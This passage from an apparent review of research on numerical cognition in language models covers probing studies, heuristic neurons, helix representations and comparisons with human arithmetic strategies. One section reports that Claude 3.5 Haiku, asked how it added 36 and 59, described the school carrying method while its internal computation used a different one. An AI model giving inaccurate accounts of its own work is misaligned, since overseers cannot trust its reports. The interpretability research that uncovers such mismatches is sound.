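This objection is especially relevant to language models, which learn about numbers from text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven models, each with seven to eight billion weights, on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10<sup>2</sup> or 580 is larger. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the model's activations. For one model, Mistral-7B, when the predictions were converted back to ordinary numbers, their median error was 2.3% on these questions and 19% on text from scientific papers.

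A weighted sum of activations can therefore recover approximate size. But on scientific notation, a probe trained only on ordinary numerals explained 56% of the variance in log size, compared with over 99% for a probe trained on both notations. The models may represent size in partly different ways for the two notations.

In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli measured the distances between a model's activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in those distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in the Mistral and Qwen models he tested.

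The training text may explain why. Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n in 500,000 web documents was roughly proportional to n<sup>−0.77</sup>, so 10 was about six times as common as 100. According to the theory of *efficient coding*, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Since small numbers are more common, it should space them farther apart than large ones. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing how often each number appears in the training text.

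Models also keep a similar arrangement of numbers across tasks. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, examined how four models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, comparison and arithmetic. The activations for different tasks mostly lay in different directions, but rotating, shifting and rescaling them closely aligned their patterns, leaving a mismatch of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. The activations also showed the distance and ratio effects, with similarity between two numbers standing in for reaction time. The size effect was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in sentences about larger numbers but not in those about smaller ones.

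### Does a model use the size it represents?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes to predict which of two numbers was larger. The probes were right on 94% to 99% of questions, while the models' answers were right on only 50% to 70%. Two of the models nearly always chose the second number, apparently copying the example in the prompt.

As with addition, the probe might be making the comparison itself, by subtracting one size from the other. Yuchi and colleagues therefore compared the sizes that their first probes had predicted. When the numbers were close, this worked much less well than the direct comparison probe in four of the seven models. These models had probably already compared the numbers, although the activations that the direct probe read might also have contained more precise sizes. After further training on such questions,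 the models answered 92% correctly on average, and 95% when the training also rewarded activations from which a probe could read the comparison.

Cacioli intervened more directly by pushing Llama's activations in the direction a probe had linked to size. In an early layer, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of only 2.8 percentage points, though that was about four times the effect of pushing in random directions. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the size direction had little more effect than a random one.

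A clear pattern in the activations therefore doesn't reliably show where the model uses size. The later layer might still use size in a way that pushing the activations in one direction can't detect. The direction was also uncertain, because the probe had 4,096 weights and was trained on only 26 numbers, so many different sets of weights would have fitted perfectly.

### Weber's law in a model's answers

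To test whether the models' answers follow Weber's law, Cacioli asked them to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". He estimated Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, both within the human range, and 0.53 for Mistral. The estimates are very uncertain. Llama's fraction could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.36, and Qwen's could be above 1.

Llama's accuracy also depended less on the ratio than a person's would. It was 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89% when it was three times the smaller. By the formula above, a person with w = 0.2 would score about 57% on the hard pairs and over 99% on the easy ones. Llama did better than this on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones, so a model can have a human-like Weber fraction and still behave very differently from people.

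Mistral scored 50% even when comparing plain numerals such as 47 and 83. Cacioli concluded that the model represents size but cannot use it for comparison. But in Cacioli (2026), *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, the same Mistral model compared numerals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The earlier failure was probably due more to how he asked the question than to the model's limits.

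A much smaller model shows a clearer ratio effect. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model with 300 million weights on sequences from randomly generated artificial systems. The model had never seen real text or numerals before the test, and its weights stayed fixed. After 8,192 examples in the prompt, it chose the larger of two three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy when one was half the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy fell in the same way, from 93% to 62%, when it had to judge whether the sum of two numbers was larger than a third. The model could also learn to continue a count exactly, even when several nines changed to zeros at once.

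Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare the ratio effect to that of preschool children, who can compare and add quantities before they learn exact sums. However, a simple heuristic can produce almost the same figures for the comparison task. Suppose a solver looks only at the first digit of each number and guesses when the digits match. When one three-digit number is half another, the first digits always differ, so the solver is always right. When the ratio is 14 to 15, the first digits match in about 65% of pairs, if the smaller numbers are evenly spread. The solver is then right on the other 35% of pairs and on half of the 65%, or about 68% overall.

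This match shows that a ratio effect isn't proof of an approximate number system, though it doesn't show that the model uses the first-digit heuristic. Researchers could test for the heuristic by comparing pairs of numbers that have the same ratio, some with different first digits and some with the same first digit. For example, 280 and 300 have a ratio of 14 to 15, as do 210 and 225. A solver that relied on rough size should find both pairs about equally hard, but a first-digit solver would always get the first pair right and have to guess on the second.

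### Digits in the activations

Cacioli's second study found that digits affect even the representation of size. In six models, the activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. He found a similar jump at 100, none at 15 and only a slight one at 150. The gap therefore appears where a numeral gains a digit. Extra tokens cannot be the only cause, because 9 and 10 are each a single token in Llama, which still shows the effect.

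People, like models, do not compare two-digit numbers by overall size alone; the individual digits also matter. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes found in 2001 that people compare 42 and 57 faster than 47 and 62, although both pairs differ by 15. In the second pair, the smaller number has the larger units digit, which seems to interfere.

Cacioli reports that Levy and Geva (2025) found exact digit codes in language models, which represent each digit of a number separately, on a circle where 9 is next to 0, as 12 is next to 1 on a clock. He argues that size matters more, because log size explained 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances he measured and the number of digits only 8% to 15%. But the number of digits measures a number's length, which is different from a code for each digit. Every number above 15 in his set also ended in zero, so the set could hardly reveal a code for the last digit.

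*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) found that a one-layer model trained on addition split the task into a parallel stream for each digit, with different procedures for different positions. That model learned only addition, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on general text adds.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own language models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers separated the model's activity into features and traced how these affected one another and the answer. They considered two obvious possibilities, that the model had memorised a huge table of sums or that it used the column method taught in school. Instead, they found two paths working in parallel:

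1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines rough values for the two numbers and arrives at about 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind the announcement, describes a feature that responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. This simplified method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. It doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the size estimate already covers the whole number.

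Each path is a heuristic, since neither can find the answer alone, and together they form a small ensemble. Describing them also takes much less space than listing every sum, since there are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers but only 100 pairs of last digits. However, a complete explanation would also have to show how the model makes its estimate precise enough.

When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers found that the model used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do it internally without such guidance.

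People can also misreport their strategies, but the children's reports in Siegler's research largely agreed with their solution times. In this example, the internal evidence contradicts the model's report, so asking a model how it solved a problem is not enough to identify its strategy.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. Part of the computation for 36 + 59 may therefore be missing from its account, and the model might add other numbers differently. Tracing a single prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

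### Two codes or two systems?

The two paths look much like the two human systems, but the model's "rough" path has to be far more precise than the human approximate system. Suppose a person had a Weber fraction of 0.10, at the precise end of the human range, and lost no further precision in adding. Their impressions of 36 and 59 would have standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.9, so the standard deviation of their estimated sum would be √(3.6² + 5.9²), or about 6.9. The estimate would miss the true sum, 95, by more than 5 on about 47% of trials. If they combined it with the correct last digit, they would often answer 85 or 105.

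The model's approximate path also starts from numerals. Mundurukú speakers could estimate quantities they had no words for, which is a large part of the evidence that people have a separate system for approximate size. A model that learns numbers only from text has no such independent access to quantity. It learns about size and digits from the same text, by the same training method.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports that models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a corkscrew. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes the helix as combining a steady trend with cycles, including one of 10 for the last digit. A single representation would then encode both a number's size and its last digit.

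Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, proposes a two-part scheme for models, based on the two human systems, that separates representing what numerals mean from carrying out exact procedures. Ni looks for a dissociation between the two in benchmark scores. But a model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another because the second is harder or the model saw fewer such problems in training.

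A double dissociation by causal intervention would be much better evidence. Researchers would disable the features for rough size and then, in a separate run, those for the last digit. If the two codes really do separate jobs, the results should look like this:

| Features disabled | Answer to 36 + 59 | "Is 36 + 59 more than 70?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | Right |
| Rough size | Ends in 5 but may be far off, such as 65 | Often wrong |
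| Last digit | Close to 95 but often with another ending, such as 93 | Right |

The researchers would need to repeat this with many sums and show that random changes of the same strength don't have the same effects. They would also need to account for parts of the network that take over when others fail.

None of the studies described here reports both results. Cacioli's interventions affected comparisons, but he didn't test whether they left exact addition intact. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a model uses the helix, since altering it changed the model's answers, but their experiment didn't separate size from the last digit.

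Even a double dissociation might not show two systems. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to different parts of a single network could produce opposite deficits in reading concrete and abstract words, although neither part was reserved for one kind of word. In a language model, the result in the table would show that researchers can disrupt size and last digit separately. To argue for two systems, they would also need evidence that the model learns or uses size and last digit independently.

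A version of the bilingual experiment could provide some of that evidence. Researchers could train a model on exact sums in one notation, such as digits, then test it on the same sums in words and on new sums. They could repeat this with approximate sums. If only the approximate training carried over, the model would resemble the bilinguals in a way that a probe cannot show.

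## Arithmetic by many partial rules inside language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two heuristics, one that estimates the sum's size and one that finds its last digit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do all four basic arithmetic operations with a much larger set, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They trace these heuristics to individual neurons.

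### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples, and did not train them further in arithmetic. Both numbers were 300 or less, and the answer had to be a single token, so the model had to produce it in one step.

They looked for the parts that matter by activation patching. Each layer of these models contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons, which work on each position separately. The researchers ran Llama3-8B on 226 − 68 but replaced one component's output with its value from another problem, such as 21 + 17. They measured the effect as

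E = ½ [(P\*(r′) − P(r′))/P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r))/P\*(r)]

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the other problem's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the change. If the change halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, E is 1.

Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Some of these heads copy the two numbers and the sign to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Researchers call the set of parts that carries out a task a *circuit*. To test this one, the team replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated its *faithfulness*:

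F = (c − z)/(m − z)

Here c is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit when only the circuit works normally, m is the same ratio for the whole model, and z is the ratio when averages replace every part. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. Faithfulness differs from accuracy, the share of problems that the circuit gets right. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and the highest logit is 25, for a wrong answer, the ratio is 0.96 but the model answers incorrectly.

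For each operation, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, for a total of 3,200. On average, two operations share 54% of their combined neurons.

### Matching neurons to rules

The researchers mapped each neuron's activation over all pairs of numbers and defined five types of rule from the patterns they saw:

| Type of rule | When the neuron responds | Example |
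|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron raises the logit of 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four values (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

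A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that fitted k problems, it selected the k problems on which a neuron responded most strongly. If the rule was about the answer, the program also considered how much the neuron's output favoured the right answer. The neuron matched the rule if at least 60% of the selected problems fitted the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

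A neuron can pass the test by chance more easily for a broad rule than for a narrow one. Half of all problems fit the rule "the first number is even", so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would still score about 50%. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and a different threshold would have changed the reported percentage.

### How the rules produce 158

For 226 − 68, the paper reports a neuron in layer 24 that responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers. The other two neurons in this table are illustrative. Each neuron adds one point to every answer that fits its rule:

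| Neuron | 148 | 158 | 159 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 (reported) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer ends in 8 (illustrative) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer between 130 and 160 (illustrative) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8, so the example needs a third rule to single out 158. Even then, its lead is small. If these points were the only logits and the model could choose any number from 0 to 999, 158 would have a probability of only 1.5%, because there are so many other answers. Many weak neurons can together give a confident answer. With five neurons for each rule, 158 would total 15 points against 10 for its nearest rivals, and its probability would be about 91%.

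The rules leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron can respond to an answer ending in 8 only if earlier parts of the network have combined the last digits of 226 and 68. The researchers found first-layer neurons that respond to properties of single numbers, including one for numbers ending in 8, but did not trace how later neurons combine these properties.

### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules matter, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. An ensemble should show a partial drop, since the other rules still favour the right answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

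For each problem, they then removed neurons whose rules fitted it, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number whose rules did not. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest stage of training they tested.

So the labels predict which neurons a sum depends on. But neurons whose rules fit a problem also tend to be more active on it, and removing active neurons should do more damage whether or not the labels are right. A stricter comparison would remove equally active neurons whose rules do not fit.

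The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. If this is typical, many of the model's mistakes are unlike a pupil's bug, because no single rule causes them.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

If the rules are about numbers, the model should use the same rules whatever the problem's format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama-3 models with one to eight billion weights the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with format. For example, the largest model got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

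They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. When they replaced the other late-layer neurons' activations with averages, most of the right answer's logit remained, but removing only the shared neurons destroyed it.

They next took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Results for division were less consistent. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

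Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The repair shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in either format. But activations copied from late layers may already contain the finished answer, so the repair does not show where the failure began. An earlier part of the network might have misread the word problem.

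Only 31% of the shared neurons matched the same set of rule types in all three formats, though the sets usually overlapped.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. For each format, they found the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

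| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other. Two random sets, each with 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. With only 13 models, the lack of a significant correlation in Italian is weak evidence that Italian is different.

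Within a single model, too, the numeral circuit was usually more active on problems the model solved in words than on those it failed. The model almost always failed when it hardly used that circuit, but using it did not guarantee success. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success at least as well as circuit use did. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why their measure works.

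The two studies can both be right, for several reasons:

- Naganna and colleagues identified neurons from correctly solved problems. De Varda and colleagues used the answers that the models actually gave, which were mostly wrong in words. Small overlaps are what one would expect if models often fail to use a circuit that they have.
- In the Llama study the answer was always a numeral. A neuron that raises the logit of "66" doesn't help a model that has to write "sixty-six", so number words probably need some different output neurons.
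- A small shared set can be enough to fix an answer even if most of the important neurons differ between formats.

Copying activations between numerals and number words in the 13 models would help show whether the shared neurons hold the result in a form that any output can use or mainly raise the logits of numerals. It should correct many failures only in the first case.

A model may also vary its method within one format. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b uses substantially different computations for closely related kinds of two-number arithmetic.

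### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that they do use an algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of quantities gives a position on a dial that completes a turn every T numbers. Together with the steady increase in a, the dials form the helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, the dials give:

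| Numbers per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The smaller dials are useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the dial for 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every dial, but the part of the helix that rises steadily with the number helps to distinguish them.

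Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by fitting it to GPT-J's activations for the first number, then patching the fitted version into a run with a different first number. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a fit that used powers of the number instead of periodic components. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses. It did less well on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the model's only representation.

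In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The main gap is in the middle step. Adding angles requires products, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes them. They accept that the dials might be only one method in an ensemble, and the helix of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

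The dials and the partial rules partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the dial for 10 would be most active when the answer ends in a certain digit, so the matching program would label it a digit-pattern rule. A neuron that responds to the dial for 2 would look like a rule about odd or even answers. At least for addition, the helix might therefore be a short description of the thousands of rules.

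The helix probably doesn't explain every rule, since the reported subtraction neuron for multiples of 8 matches none of its four periods. The two studies also gave GPT-J different tasks. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in the helix study, which used numbers up to 99 and included instructions in the prompt, but 23% in the study of rules, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions.

### Learning the easy digits first

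Other researchers have looked for an explanation in how models learn. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right over 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle, no better than guessing.

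Deng and colleagues' explanation is that models first learn shortcuts that use very few input digits. They measure the quality of a shortcut by setting all the other input digits to zero and checking how often the product still has the right digit in the relevant place. In 27 × 38 = 1026, the final 6 follows from 7 × 8 = 56 alone, and the last digits of the two inputs determine the last digit of the product in every multiplication. The leading digits predict the first digit of the answer fairly well. Middle digits depend on several products and carries, so no shortcut with few digits predicts them well.

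This account correctly describes the order of learning, but that order does not show that models learn shortcuts instead of an algorithm. A pupil doing long multiplication also has more products to add and more carries to track in the middle columns. A model that learned the algorithm imperfectly could therefore have the same accuracy curve.

Deng and colleagues' results on written steps are more informative. Training on answers alone gave 73% accuracy, training on standard long multiplication gave 86%, and training on repeated addition gave 91%. Both methods used three steps, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference between them. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the steps of repeated addition having more predictable results.

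### Human strategies in small networks

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a similar order of learning but interpreted it in almost the opposite way. They trained small one-layer networks from scratch on arithmetic alone. When multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit, the networks learned the first and last digits of the answer fastest. The researchers attribute this to the steps of the school method, in which the ones digit needs no incoming carry and the first digit consists only of a carry.

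They also found that attention heads specialised in these steps. In a network with three heads, removing one mainly impaired single-digit multiplication, while removing each of the other two mainly impaired a different part of carrying. These removals give causal evidence that the steps are separate, which a learning curve cannot provide.

Qiu and colleagues then tried three changes based on how people calculate. The network could write the answer starting from the ones digit, write out intermediate steps, or have more layers, which they compare to greater mental capacity. For problems in which both numbers had several digits, accuracy was:

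| Change | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Ones digit first | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Ones digit first and more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| Written steps and more layers | 99.3% | 100% |

Producing the ones digit first helps a network multiply, once it has enough layers, but harms division. People likewise start long multiplication from the right and long division from the left. Qiu and colleagues suggest that networks and people may share cognitive processes. A simpler explanation is that any system that does arithmetic one digit at a time does better when each digit builds on earlier ones.

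### Where the accounts conflict

The four accounts predict different things, so they are not just different names for one result:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Partial rules | Removing the neurons for one rule mainly harms the problems that fit it |
| Helix | Turning one number's dial for 10 by 36° raises the answer's last digit by one on every sum |
| Shortcuts | A model learns a digit earlier if fewer input digits are enough to predict it |
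| Human-like steps | Damage to one part of the network harms one step, such as carrying, wherever it occurs |

Several of these predictions can be true of one model. A network could learn easy digits first, represent numbers on dials and read the dials with neurons that look like partial rules. The accounts conflict mainly over whether an algorithm connects these parts. Finding that turning a dial had the same effect on every sum would favour the helix account, but if it worked on only some sums, the network would be closer to a bag of separate rules.

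The answer may also differ between networks. Qiu's four-head network got 100% of 10,000 new problems right when it multiplied by a single digit and wrote the ones digit first, so it may well have learned an algorithm for numbers of that length. Llama3-8B, which learned arithmetic only as a small part of learning to predict text, got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right in the study of partial rules.

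### Which models the findings cover

The evidence for heuristic neurons comes from open models with one to 70 billion weights, mostly from the Llama family. The models had to answer short problems immediately, usually with a single token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently, because the methods people learn at school work on separate digits.

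The most capable models can write out their reasoning or use a tool such as a calculator. A model that writes out long multiplication follows an algorithm in its text, even if it uses partial rules to find each single-digit product. With a calculator, it only has to enter the right problem and copy the result. The neuron studies may therefore describe how such a model carries out one short step, but they do not show how it solves a long problem or how accurate it can be.

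## Which explanations of mixed strategies carry over to neural networks

Cognitive scientists developed their explanations of mixed strategies for people, and these may not work for neural networks. The most direct test is to give people and networks the same problems. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, did this with *transitive inference*, such as working out from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" that A is taller than C.

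They distinguish two strategies for comparing items in an order. In the *geometric* strategy, a person has already learned where each item stands and compares the two positions. This is probably how most people know that a windmill is larger than a toaster. In the *algebraic* strategy, the person goes through the given statements step by step, as most people would after reading comparisons of four strangers' heights.

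Researchers can tell the strategies apart by varying the distance between the two items in the order. Distant positions are harder to confuse, so the geometric strategy should become more accurate with distance. The algebraic strategy should become less accurate, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. In an invented example, a person's memory of each position varies with a standard deviation of one place, and each reasoning step fails 10% of the time, after which the person guesses:

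| Distance between the items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing learned positions | 76% | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Reasoning step by step | 95% | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| Each strategy on half of the trials | 86% | 91% | 91% | 88% |

The bottom row suggests that distance hardly matters, although it strongly affects both strategies. Siegler's averages for children's addition were misleading for the same reason.

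### People and networks on the same task

In the human experiment, 40 people learned over 100 trials which of seven pictures imaginary aliens preferred. On one test, they compared the familiar pictures while the clues were hidden, and on another, they compared new pictures with all the clues in view. Accuracy rose with distance for the familiar pictures and fell for the new ones. Response times increased steeply with distance for the new pictures but did not change reliably for the familiar ones.

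Russin and colleagues found the same two patterns in small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models). They had trained these networks to write out reasoning steps, so the networks' ability to reason that way is not surprising.

Language models are a better test because nobody had trained them for this experiment. The familiar questions were comparisons such as which of two countries has more people. For the new questions, the models received statements about the heights of people with common first names. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar questions and fell on the new ones.

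But the models showed this pattern when they answered immediately, without writing out steps. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons step by step as a person does. Russin and colleagues speculate that a model with a fixed number of layers can link only a limited number of statements in one pass. When the models wrote out their reasoning, 18 of 19 wrote more for the new questions than for the familiar ones, and wrote more as the distance grew.

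Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a model can reproduce a human pattern without sharing the mechanism behind it. Russin and colleagues therefore also disabled each strategy separately:

| Intervention | Familiar items, immediate answer | Given statements, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction in the activations that encodes rank | Accuracy fell | Little change |
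| Disable the attention heads that read the relevant statements | Little change | Accuracy fell |

Disabling two heads in the small networks and 32 of 4,096 in the language model Qwen3-32B gave similar results. This kind of double dissociation, still missing for the size and last digit of a sum, is good evidence that the two strategies depend on largely separate parts. However, the two columns also differ in whether the model wrote out its reasoning, so the result does not show how the strategies would interact within a single immediate answer.

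### Splitting behaviour by strategy

Siegler sorted trials by what children told him. With a network, a researcher can instead remove a part and see which answers change.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 numbers. Each network had two layers with one attention head in each. The networks received the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the attention head in the second layer, some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the others sorted almost none.

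The two algorithms compete during training, and each network ends up with one of them. The networks are therefore more like two children who each know one method than one child who knows both. Grouping the networks by algorithm is still useful, because only those that need both heads can also sort much longer lists. On the task of finding the smallest number in a list, the simpler networks did better on longer lists. On a third task, making up an amount from coins, the networks did not fall into such clear groups.

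Most of the networks that need both heads could still find the next number in order without the second head when that number was only one higher. They needed the second head when the gap was larger. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on whole lists, without splitting the problems by gap, would conclude that the second head was always necessary.

So Siegler's method carries over well when strategies differ between networks or between recognisable kinds of problem.

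### Explaining strategies by training

VanLehn traced many subtraction bugs to the examples that pupils had practised. Researchers can make the same kind of argument about a network and check it by retraining the network on different examples.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why some networks memorise their training tasks while others learn a general rule. In one experiment, a network saw coloured balls drawn from one of many urns and had to predict the next colour. A network that memorises infers which training urn the balls probably came from and predicts using that urn's proportions. A network that generalises estimates the proportions from the colours drawn so far.

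Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and draws from a new urn give 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. A memorising network assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% probability of being red. A generalising network gives it a probability of about 60%.

The networks memorised when there were few urns and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first but memorised after longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. In outline,

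log odds of memorising = advantage in fit − extra complexity

The advantage in fit matters more as training continues, while the extra complexity grows with the number of urns. The full model has three adjustable parameters and predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights, even under conditions it was not fitted to. This is the strongest example so far of a short theory replacing a list of mechanisms, although the networks were small and the theory covers only two strategies.

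The strategy that a network learns also depends on how quickly it can learn each one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on symbol sequences from K different random processes. In each process, the current symbol determined the probabilities of the next. They found two thresholds:

| Number of processes | What the network learns |
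|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the processes |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It generalises, then memorises if training lasts long enough |
| Above about 7,000 | It generalises and probably never memorises |

They explain the lower threshold by competition between two circuits. If circuits a and b give predictions π<sub>a</sub> and π<sub>b</sub>, the network's prediction is roughly

π = θπ<sub>a</sub> + (1 − θ)π<sub>b</sub>

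where θ is the weight on circuit a. Training shifts the weight towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. That circuit then learns faster and the other more slowly, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory of strategy selection, early success has a similar effect on people.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, which roughly doubled the lower threshold. Slowing the learning changed neither the data nor what the network could compute, so a theory based only on which strategy best suits the data would not predict this increase.

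The data and learning speeds do not always determine which strategy a network learns. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 processes. Some soon learned to generalise, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps. Near a threshold, we can use training history to estimate the odds of each strategy, but not to predict which one a particular network will learn.

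For very simple networks, mathematicians can prove which data lead to which strategy. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a task in which a marker appears twice and the network has to repeat the symbol that followed its first appearance. In the training sequences, equally many irrelevant symbols come before each marker. The network can therefore find the answer either by looking for the earlier marker or by going to the middle of the sequence. Only the method of looking for the marker works if the two gaps differ. Let q<sub>ℓ</sub> be the proportion of training sequences with a gap of length ℓ. The diversity of the data then depends on

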